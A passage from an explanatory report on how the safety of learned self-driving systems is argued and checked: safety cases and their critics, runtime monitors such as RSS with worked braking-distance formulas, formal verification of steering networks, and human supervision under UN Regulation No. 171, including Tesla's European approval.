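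The calculation assumes that the test encounters are a fair sample of real ones. If one real encounter in 200 involves a person in a wheelchair, and the network never yields to wheelchairs, the true failure rate is at least five times the limit. The network would still pass all 3,000 tests if none of them included a wheelchair. A manufacturer can reduce this risk somewhat in a modular system by testing each module separately, but it can test a pure end-to-end system only as a whole.

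### Argument patterns for learned components

Researchers have tried to strengthen the support for claims like the one about the network's decision by developing argument patterns, which are reusable templates for part of a safety case, with blanks for the details of a particular system. A well-known set is AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. A developer using AMLAS must argue separately that the network's safety requirements are right, that the data suit those requirements, that the training was sound, that the tests are adequate and that the network will work within the larger system. For the night crossing, the developer would have to show that the data include enough wheelchair users in the dark, and an assessor could count them. Developers and researchers have written safety cases for pedestrian detection at crossings and for SMIRK,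 an emergency braking system that uses machine learning.

Patterns like these make a gross omission less likely, but they do not explain why the network yields. Lee and colleagues observe that classical safety cases rest mostly on deduction from a known design, whereas a case for a modern AI system has to rely on statistics and comparisons with an existing system. Often nobody has certified the system used for comparison. They also warn that when a company builds on another firm's model, that model may change after approval. Their work covers AI in general, and they try out their templates on a system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

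The newest driving models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, take in camera images and written or spoken language, and output driving actions, often with an explanation in words. This adds a further problem, because a passenger can tell the car to reverse when a child is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAISE for handling such instructions. It starts with the hazard ratings from ISO 26262 and adds "safe events", which are instructions the car ought to follow, together with their expected outcomes. One pattern then structures the argument for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and another does the same for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both split the claim by situation, such as being at an intersection, overtaking or reversing.

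Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. Their top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the simulator, where pedestrians and other vehicles behave randomly, so the case doesn't support claims about real streets. The method organizes evidence from the system's existing documents and outputs, and leaves any missing tests to others. The team also left several hard problems for later work, including ambiguous or hostile instructions, inconsistent perception and explainability. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the scene, so a model that misreads the scene could accept a dangerous instruction even if it has learned to refuse those it recognizes as dangerous.

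### What the companies have published

The main standard for safety cases in this field is UL 4600, from the American standards organization UL. According to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), a developer following it must present a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard lists the minimum topics the developer must consider but leaves the form of the argument open, so two companies can follow it and produce very different cases. It also suggests that developers state the limitations of their arguments.

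Favarò and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, describe the company's approach. Its top-level goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning no risk that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances. Under that goal, Waymo divides hazards into those of the car's architecture (a sensor fails), its behavior (it turns across another car's path) and its daily operation (a remote worker gives it bad information). Waymo supports a claim about each test method by arguing that the pass mark is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it.

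One of these methods compares the Waymo car in conflict scenarios with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the road. To pass, the car must do at least as well as the model across groups of scenarios. This standard is more demanding than the average driver in crash statistics. But the method covers only conflicts that someone else starts, so Waymo needs other methods for dangers that its own car creates. Waymo presents its arguments in tables, with one column for limitations and another for rejected alternatives and the reasons Waymo rejected them.

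In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo later published the twelve criteria it uses to decide on a release. Several concern the driving itself, including predicted crash rates, obedience to traffic rules, behavior near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car gets stuck. Others concern whether the company has finished its hazard analyses or dealt with known bugs. For traffic rules, Waymo turns the law into testable requirements and sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios. For the rules it prioritizes, it also compares success rates on the road or in simulation with a target. The claim about unmarked crossings would fit this scheme well.

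An outsider still could not check that claim, because the paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators must first agree on which measurements to use. They add that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one figure, so the final decision rests on judgment. The owner of each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or refuses the release. The board can cap the fleet's mileage, choose where the cars may drive and roll the software out gradually. It also approves the targets, but the company sets them before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax a target that a version has just missed.

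Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published an outline of its safety case online. Its top claim, that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, rests on five sub-claims: that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy. This last claim is unusual because it makes the company's own conduct part of the argument. As with Waymo, the public can read the structure of the case but not the supporting evidence. In Waymo's 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues write that the quality of a safety argument, whether good or poor, does not imply the same quality in the driving system.

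### Paper safety

The obvious objection is that the party writing the case also wants approval. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has pressed this objection hardest, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and in later papers. As *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarizes the criticism, a team that sets out to show a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest. This is confirmation bias, and it does not require dishonesty. In the crossing example, an honest engineer who wants 3,000 passes may discard a failed test as unrealistic and never think to discard a passed one. Leveson also objects that companies often write the case after finishing the design, when a serious flaw is expensive to fix.

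*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, deny that companies always write them at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible objection. They add that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost.

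The worst known example involves the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that went back to design changes made decades earlier. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

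Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, described the safety case in a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said it took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft was involved, and few of them knew it existed. The team left 40% of the risks not properly resolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave called the result a culture of "paper safety".

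Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to the review, as quoted in Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. So a good record had made the people who wrote the safety argument careless. The same could happen at a company whose robotaxis crash far less often than human drivers. Its engineers would have good reason to think the cars safe on average, and might not look hard enough for the rare cases in which they are unsafe.

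Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable, but recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would ask what could go wrong instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and written with help from the people who operate the equipment. At a robotaxi company, these would include the remote staff and the mechanics, who see the cars fail more often than the case's writers do.

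### Assessors, indicators and revisions

Defenders of safety cases answer that outsiders can supply the doubt that a case's writers lack. Waymo has taken some steps towards this. Within the company, the team that writes the case is separate from the teams that run the tests, and another reviewer looks for bias. Waymo (2025) also announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company it had hired, had spent several months auditing its safety case program and its remote assistance. For the safety case, the auditors read the company's policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the program meets an international standard and an industry group's guidance.

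Waymo describes this as an audit of how it manages its safety case. It does not report that the auditors tested whether the claims about driving are true. Haddon-Cave listed this weakness among the failings of military safety cases, whose auditors tended to look at process rather than substance. At Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Using an independent adviser does not guarantee a sound safety case either. The Nimrod team had one, the defense company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave held it partly to blame.

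An assessor could audit the crossing claim more thoroughly without understanding the network's weights. She could choose the 3,000 encounters herself, include wheelchair users and people in dark coats, run them on the exact software that the company wants to release, and count the failures. She would need access to the system, a budget and the skill to think of pedestrians that the company had not thought of. These requirements are demanding, but they have more to do with money and power than with the limits of what anyone can know.

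Road data can also show that a safety argument is wrong. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold that puts the claim in doubt. At the night crossing, the indicator could be the share of encounters in which the car fails to yield. The top claim allows 10 failures in 5,000 encounters. If the claim were true, the fleet would record 20 or more failures by chance less than 1% of the time. A count of 20 therefore means the claim is very probably false, and the company should restrict the cars until it has fixed the problem. The indicator can reveal the problem before anyone is hurt, which is a large advantage over waiting for crash statistics. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* would apply the same check more widely and watch for changes in the traffic around the car as well as in the car.

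An indicator works only if somebody notices the failures. A driving network that fails to detect a pedestrian, as Cruise's software failed to detect the one under its car, will probably not record the encounter, so the count could omit the worst failures. A trustworthy indicator for the crossing therefore needs a source other than the driving network, such as people who review random stretches of video, a separate detector or complaints from the public.

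A company must also revise its case when the evidence changes, and some regulators are turning this into a legal duty. After Nimrod, it is hard to defend a safety case that is never updated, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) includes periodic review in its procedure. Driving software changes much faster than a military aircraft. If the company retrains its network, the evidence about the rule and the brakes still holds, but the 3,000 encounters are evidence about the old version. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's reviews combine tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions that it considers still relevant. Waymo has to argue for that relevance too. A company could instead rerun all the encounters in simulation, but it would have to show that the simulated pedestrians look and move enough like real ones.

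## The view that checkable limits must surround the learned driver

Retraining a driving network makes much of the evidence about it out of date. To avoid this, people who want checkable limits around the learned driver would base the safety argument on a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler component that checks each driving action the network proposes and can override it. The network could then stay opaque, because people would need to understand only the monitor and the maneuver that replaces a rejected proposal.

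The company can then retrain the network without redoing the proof about the monitor. An inspector can read a short list of rules, and engineers can trace each intervention to the rule that triggered it. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai also argued to Axios against relying on a single network, because even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and a car can't start over after a mistake. Waymo (2026) calls its onboard checking layer "non-negotiable".

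### A driver, a monitor and a fallback

Most such designs follow the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a high-performance controller together with a verified one that takes over when safety is under threat. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how this works in a car, which repeats the following steps many times a minute:

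1. The learned driver proposes a path or a command.
2. The monitor checks a condition written in mathematical terms, such as a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. The condition mentions only present positions and speeds, so a computer can check it at once.
3. If the condition holds, the car does what the network proposed.
4. If the condition is about to fail, a fallback maneuver replaces the proposal. It is usually something simple, such as braking to a stop, and engineers have proved that it avoids a collision if it starts while the condition still holds.
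5. Once the condition holds again, the network resumes driving. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) requires it to hold "robustly" first.

The proof covers only the monitor and the fallback, so the network's complexity doesn't affect it. Designs differ in how much of the network's output they replace. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes SafetyNet, which modifies an end-to-end network's path if the path is physically impossible for the car to follow, breaks a traffic rule or will probably lead to a collision.

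### A following distance with a proof

The best-known set of conditions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five rules that any driving instructor would accept. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, insist on the right of way or hurry past places with a poor view, and must avoid a crash if that is possible without causing another. They then turn these rules into formulas. The first becomes a minimum gap, d, between a self-driving car and the vehicle ahead:

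d = max(0, v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max))

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which is the self-driving one, and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- t is the response time, between the moment the gap becomes unsafe and the moment the rear car brakes.
- a is the hardest that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the lowest rate at which the rear car will then brake.
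- b_max is the highest rate at which the front car might brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². In the half second before it brakes, the rear car covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 m to stop, for a total of 68.2 m. The front car stops in 25 m. The difference is about 43 m, or a little over two seconds of driving.

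If the gap shrinks to less than this, the car must respond within t and brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. To prove that this prevents a collision, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates throughout the response time while the front car brakes as hard as it can. Once the two speeds match, the front car stays slower until both have stopped, because it brakes harder. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and transferred it to code that can run in simulation.

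### The numbers that the proof needs

The guarantee holds only if the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never rolls backward, and the rear car's brakes deliver b_min. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) notes that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s². If the front car in the example braked that hard, a rear car braking at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 14 mph. Choosing a higher b_max makes such a collision less likely but lengthens every gap. With no limit on b_max, the rear car would have to treat each moving vehicle as if it were standing still and keep 68 m back.

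Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula and its published proof miss. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, with the other values unchanged. The formula then gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car would come to rest behind the front one. But the rear car closes in by 2.4 m before its better brakes take effect, so the cars would collide while braking if the gap were any smaller than that. The team added a term for this case. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed one of its three authors.

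A larger difficulty is that nobody knows the true braking rates. They depend on tires, brake wear, slope and whatever is on the road, and the two cars may be on different surfaces. For two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph), Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps ranging from 1.4 m, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind one that can barely slow down, to 727 m, for a rear car on ice behind one with excellent grip. A car that always allowed for the worst case would leave too large a gap to be useful on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own proven gap. This leaves uncertain whether the car has correctly recognized the conditions it is in, which no proof can settle.

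Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the numbers, because choosing them means deciding what one driver may expect of another. The engineering association IEEE has taken a step in this direction with its standard IEEE 2846, which it describes as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions that developers must consider in safety models for automated driving (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether a model should allow for someone suddenly jumping sideways into the road, or only for what is reasonably foreseeable from experience. The standard applies to any safety model, including RSS, and IEEE has since amended it.

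### A guard around a trained driver

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, measured the effect of adding a monitor to TransFuser v6, a strong end-to-end research model. They left its weights unchanged and had the monitor check the model's commands against five rules before they reached the simulated car's controls. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance. If a command breaks a rule, the monitor replaces it with the nearest command that breaks none.

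The test used 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but in one, the objects look different or are arranged differently than in training. The table gives the results for these unfamiliar routes.

| Share of unfamiliar routes on which the car... | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without a serious error | 70.7% | 81.3% |
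| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Hit a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit another vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

On familiar routes, where the network already drove well, the guard made almost no difference to the success rate (93.3% without it and 92.3% with it). The guard therefore helped most on unfamiliar routes, where a developer has the least reason to trust the network, and this strongly supports the view. Yet almost a fifth of the unfamiliar routes still ended in failure. The guard can only restrict what the network proposes. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, the only good command left to the guard was to stop, and the car stayed there until time ran out.

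### When the monitor has the wrong scene

A monitor can apply its rules only to the objects it receives. The guard just described gets its list of objects and its map from the network it guards, and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that its guarantees depend on perception reporting the hazard correctly. In the Cruise accident of October 2023, the software did not detect the pedestrian under the car, so a rule about keeping clear of pedestrians would not have stopped the car from moving off.

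The checker may also rely on AI, as Waymo's does, which weakens the claim that people can understand the part that can overrule the learned driver. Some researchers use vision-language models, which interpret images and text, as the safety layer. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* avoids them because they can be slow and can produce hallucinations, which the safety layer is meant to catch.

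Mobileye's answer is redundant sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would build three sensing systems on different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. If each system has probability p of missing a danger in an hour of driving, the probability that at least two miss it is at most 3cp², where c is 1 if their errors are independent and higher if their errors tend to coincide. False alarms add the same amount. If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1, the total is 0.6 errors per billion hours, which meets Mobileye's target of no more than one. Each system would need about 100,000 hours of testing instead of a billion.

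The benefit of the vote then depends on c. If the three systems always failed together, the vote would be no better than a single system, and its rate of missed dangers would be 10,000 times the target. There is some reason for optimism, because the sensors have different physical weaknesses. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, while metal objects can mislead radar but not cameras. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a camera will tend to miss objects whereas lidar will tend to report objects that aren't there. Measuring c directly is difficult. If two systems are independent, they will miss the same danger about once in ten billion hours, so confirming their independence on the road would take more test driving than the vote saves.

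Even so, a second kind of sensor helps. In one simulated test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated toward it. The guard, which also used radar to detect solid objects of any kind, braked. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so it cannot argue that a second kind of sensor would catch such errors.

### Proofs about the network itself

Another response is to prove something about the learned part before the car drives. Formal verification establishes what a network can do with any image in a mathematically defined set, while a test covers only one image at a time. The usual method, bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take a neuron that outputs 2x − y, or zero if that is negative. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation through every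 layer gives a range that must contain the steering command. The calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower. If it falls within the required limits, the steering command is therefore proven to stay within them for every image in the set. If it extends beyond them, the network may still meet the limits, because the calculated range may be too wide.

Few studies handle camera images directly, because the images have so many pixels in so little order, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026). Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did so for end-to-end steering in CARLA. On each of two roads, they trained one network in clear weather only and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons and steered a simulated Tesla Model 3 from one camera, while an ordinary controller held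 the speed at 20 mph.

At regular points along the road, the researchers rendered the same view in clear and degraded conditions, then set out to verify the network on every blend of the two images. The car had 2.19 feet to spare on each side of its lane, and they calculated that a steering error of about 0.8 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds would use up that margin. A network passed if no combination of blends could push its average steering error along the route above about 0.8 degrees.

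| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear weather only | Proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |
| City road, clear weather only | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| City road, all conditions | Not proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |

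The calculation agreed with the simulated drives in 10 of the 12 cases, and no network that passed left its lane. In the other two cases, Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of fog or darkness, varying from point to point, that would exceed the limit, but no simulated lap included such a pattern. Ten strengths at each of the city road's 133 points would make 10^133 combinations, too many to drive, but the calculation covered them all in a few minutes.

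The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the team fitted the figure of 1.85 seconds to the highway laps, so half of the cases were not an independent test. On the city road, the network trained in clear weather exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, which Ghalan and colleagues present as failures hidden between the test cases. But the network left its lane on laps with fog and low sun at full strength, where the calculated error was only 69% and 37% of the limit respectively, so the intermediate failures can't explain those laps. Averaging the error over the whole route may have concealed a sharp error in one place.

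The proofs also bound only how far the weather shifts the steering from its clear-weather value. They do not cover braking or other road users, and the team had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it differently each time. Larger networks require more computation to verify, so the team did not verify even the larger network used to train these small ones to steer. Formal verification is therefore a promising source of evidence for one claim in a safety case, but it is far from proving that a commercial driving network is safe.

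### Conflicting rules and too much caution

On a single road, the RSS rules for different vehicles do not conflict. The car calculates the maximum acceleration allowed by the rules for each nearby vehicle and stays within the lowest limit. Where roads meet, the rules can contradict one another. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the rules require a car to continue straight because of a vehicle on one route and to follow a curve because of a vehicle on another. The researchers deal with such conflicts by adding definitions for routes that cross, including which route has priority.

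Each kind of situation needs its own rule and its own proof, and Hasuo describes the number of situations as huge. Where no rule applies, the network drives without this protection. Hasuo replies that a partial set of rules still protects the car in the situations it covers, and that a rule stays proved forever, so the set can only grow. That is a good reason to install a monitor, but it doesn't prove that the whole car is safe. Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the open challenges of end-to-end driving.

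In dense traffic, a car that leaves 43 m in front of it at 45 mph gives other drivers room to cut in. If one does, the car must brake to restore the gap, which may surprise the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic, and that braking hard at speed for an object that isn't there can cause a crash. The fallback can also put a car in danger, as when hard braking left the Cruise car standing in the junction in June 2022.

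Waymo's record suggests that a company can manage this risk, since its cars have a checking layer and the IIHS comparison gave no sign that other vehicles run into them unusually often. But the record can't show which effects come from the checking layer and which come from everything else Waymo does.

### Crashes without blame

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, because no car can avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules.

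RSS still allows crashes that a passenger would want the car to avoid. Suppose a self-driving car is following another car at the correct distance when that car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stopped vehicle. The self-driving car may be unable to stop in time. Under RSS it is not to blame, because it was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The car that swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such a crash has no clear culprit. They could rule it out by requiring every car to keep enough distance to stop for a hidden obstacle. At 67 mph that distance is about 45 m, even with very hard braking and no delay, and they point out that people commonly drive much closer.

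Their fifth rule narrows the difference between avoiding blame and avoiding crashes. It requires the self-driving car to brake or swerve to avoid a crash when another driver behaves badly, if it can do so without endangering anyone else. The remaining difference matters most when a manufacturer chooses its own numbers. A lower b_max, the hardest braking the formula assumes from the car in front, permits shorter gaps and smoother traffic. It also moves the blame for some rear-end crashes from the self-driving car to a driver in front who braked harder than that.

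## The view that a human supervisor makes the car safe enough

A runtime monitor protects a car only in situations that somebody has written a rule for. People who favor human supervision want a person to handle the rest. That person only has to see that the network is steering toward the oncoming lane and turn the wheel back, without needing to know why it is steering there.

People cope well with situations they have never met because they can use what they know from outside driving, whereas a network is limited to what its training covered. A driver who sees a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a mattress coming loose on the car ahead, has a fair idea of what will happen next because they already know about police officers and mattresses.

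People and machines also tend to fail for different reasons. People make mistakes when they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Software doesn't have those problems, but it may accelerate toward a painted wall, which people seldom do. If the two make mistakes at different times, each can catch the other's, and the pair may be safer than either alone. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, applies this reasoning to Tesla's supervised system. It describes the system as a supplement to the driver and concludes that correct use makes the roads safer.

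Supervision also gives a developer experience that it could not safely get otherwise. Each time the human takes over, the developer can add the scene to the training data, since the network may have handled it badly. By the time the company removes the human, its software has been through many rare situations with someone there to correct it. A new system cannot get that experience from a crash record or a safety case.

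### Four kinds of supervisor

"A human supervises the car" can describe four quite different jobs.

| Supervisor | What they must notice | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Owner using driver assistance | Any mistake, including one that comes with no warning | Sometimes a second or two |
| Fallback user | A request to take over, and obvious faults such as a burst tire | About ten seconds |
| Paid safety driver | Any mistake, often by unfinished software | Sometimes a second or two |
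| Remote assistance staff | A question from the car | As long as the car can safely wait |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known supervised driving system for car owners. According to RDW, drivers using the European version may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be able to take the wheel at once, and they remain responsible for everything the car does.

Mercedes-Benz designed its Drive Pilot system for a fallback user. The company introduced it in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic but left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. Mercedes told drivers they could watch a film while the system drove but had to take over within ten seconds of a request. If they didn't, the car would brake to a stop.

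When Waymo tests in a new city, it puts specialists behind the wheel to watch the car and take control if necessary. They have the same task as a Tesla owner, but they have training, a shift schedule and an employer who can check their work.

Waymo's remote staff never drive its cars. The company compares their role to phoning a friend. The car sends a question, a person answers, and the car's software determines how to use the answer. California's April 2026 rules treat such remote assistants differently from remote drivers, who drive from a distance. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, the state sets qualification and training standards for both, but only remote drivers need a special permit. Assistants must hold a driver's license.

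Only the owner and the safety driver can catch a silent failure, an error that comes with no warning, because a car that misreads a scene without detecting a problem will not send a question or request a takeover. Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. Waymo said that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, its cars sent so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals that some waited too long for an answer.

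### What UN Regulation No. 171 expects of the driver

In Europe, an authority must approve a driver assistance system before anyone can sell it. The main rules, which apply to Level 2 systems, are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

The regulation relies on the driver to make up for what the system can't do. It allows a system that may not obey every traffic rule in every country, because the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". It also requires that the driver have time to react and correct whatever the system does, even when it fails. A manufacturer can, for example, limit how sharply the system steers. That helps if the car turns when it shouldn't, but not if it fails to brake.

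In the regulation, UNECE also warns of the arrangement's main weakness, which is that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less closely.

Governments have since extended what these systems may do. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records the adoption of a second series of amendments. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the amendments allow hands-off driving on motorways. They also let the car start maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, on any type of road if the driver's hands are on the wheel. ETSC, a road safety group, opposes the change. It argues that people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in within a split second.

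Some governments had doubts too. The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) show that China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one, which did not answer the question. Norway also warned that the new permissions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

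### Tesla's approval in Europe

RDW approved Tesla's system for the Netherlands on April 10, 2026. The tests took 18 months and included 1.6 million kilometers of European road data, according to The Next Web (2026). American human drivers would have roughly four police-reported crashes over that distance, about a million miles, so the distance alone is weak evidence of how often the supervised car crashes.

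The system does not fully meet Regulation No. 171. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that Tesla therefore needs an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, for which the European Commission is examining whether the system is as safe as one that complies. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) adds that the approved functions appear to go beyond even the new amendments.

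*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that France, Germany and other countries pressed Tesla for changes, and that RDW announced on November 3 that it had approved a set of them. Drivers could previously set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and the maximum is now 10%. Jakobi adds that this margin resets to zero each time the car starts, that inattentive drivers get earlier warnings, and that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h (81 mph). Tesla also renamed the system in Europe from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving.

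EU countries are due to vote on December 15, 2026. Approval for the whole EU needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). France, previously one of the main critics, announced on December 4 that it would vote in favor. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries, most of them small, have followed the Dutch approval, and that a rejection would invalidate all of these national approvals. Jakobi says they would lapse six months after a rejection.

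RDW argues that strict, continuous monitoring of the driver makes Tesla's system safer than other driver assistance. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* replies that there is no public evidence that the system improves safety, and that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance features that EU law already requires. It also cites two US investigations, one into cars running red lights and the other into failures to warn the driver. RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. That is a fair reason not to apply American findings directly to Europe, but it does not show that the system improves safety.

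### How a car checks that its driver is watching

Driver monitoring relies mainly on a camera and on sensors in the steering wheel. The small camera, often with infrared light so that it works at night, films the driver's face. Software locates the eyes and head, estimates where the driver is looking and checks whether that is an area that matters for driving, such as the road ahead or the mirrors. One type of wheel sensor measures the slight resistance of a hand when the wheel moves, which a weight hung on the wheel can imitate. Another type detects the touch of skin electrically.

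The original version of Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to monitor both eyes and hands. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. For a driver who looks away and doesn't look back, it sets these latest times:

- After 5 seconds, the car must tell the driver to look at the road.
- After 8 seconds, the warning must become more intense and include a sound or vibration.
- After 13 seconds, the car must instruct the driver to take control.
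- After 18 seconds, the car must begin bringing itself to a safe stop.

At 45 mph, a car covers about 100 m before the first of these deadlines and 360 m before the last. A glance back at the road as short as a fifth of a second may reset the process, although manufacturers must have a way to deal with drivers who keep looking away. If the car has had to start stopping itself more than once, the driver must not be able to switch the system back on until the next trip.

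These checks make it much harder to sleep or read behind the wheel. But a driver can face the road without thinking about it, and UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly detect a wandering mind. The checks also don't help an attentive driver judge whether the car is about to make a mistake.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped truck at 20 m/s (45 mph), and its driver has learned that it normally brakes at a gentle 3 m/s². At that rate, it should start braking 67 m from the truck. Braking as hard as it can, at say 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop. A driver who is waiting for the car to brake therefore has 42 m, or about two seconds, to notice that it hasn't, decide that this is an error and press the pedal. The driver could look away for that entire time without triggering a warning.

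A display of the car's planned path would help because it could reveal the mistake earlier. Regulation No. 171 calls for at least three seconds' notice, where possible, before a maneuver the car starts by itself. But a display can show only the planned path, which may change or look reasonable until the last moment.

### The machine's failures and the human's misses

Supervision prevents a crash only if the human notices the failure, understands that they must step in, and acts before it causes harm. If a driver notices 95% of failures, recognizes the need to step in for 98% of those, and acts in time in 97% of the cases they recognize, they prevent about 90% of the crashes (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97).

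Let f be the number of failures per million miles that would each cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and let m be the share that the human misses. If the two are independent, so that the human is no more likely to be inattentive when the machine fails than at any other time, then:

crashes per million miles = f × m

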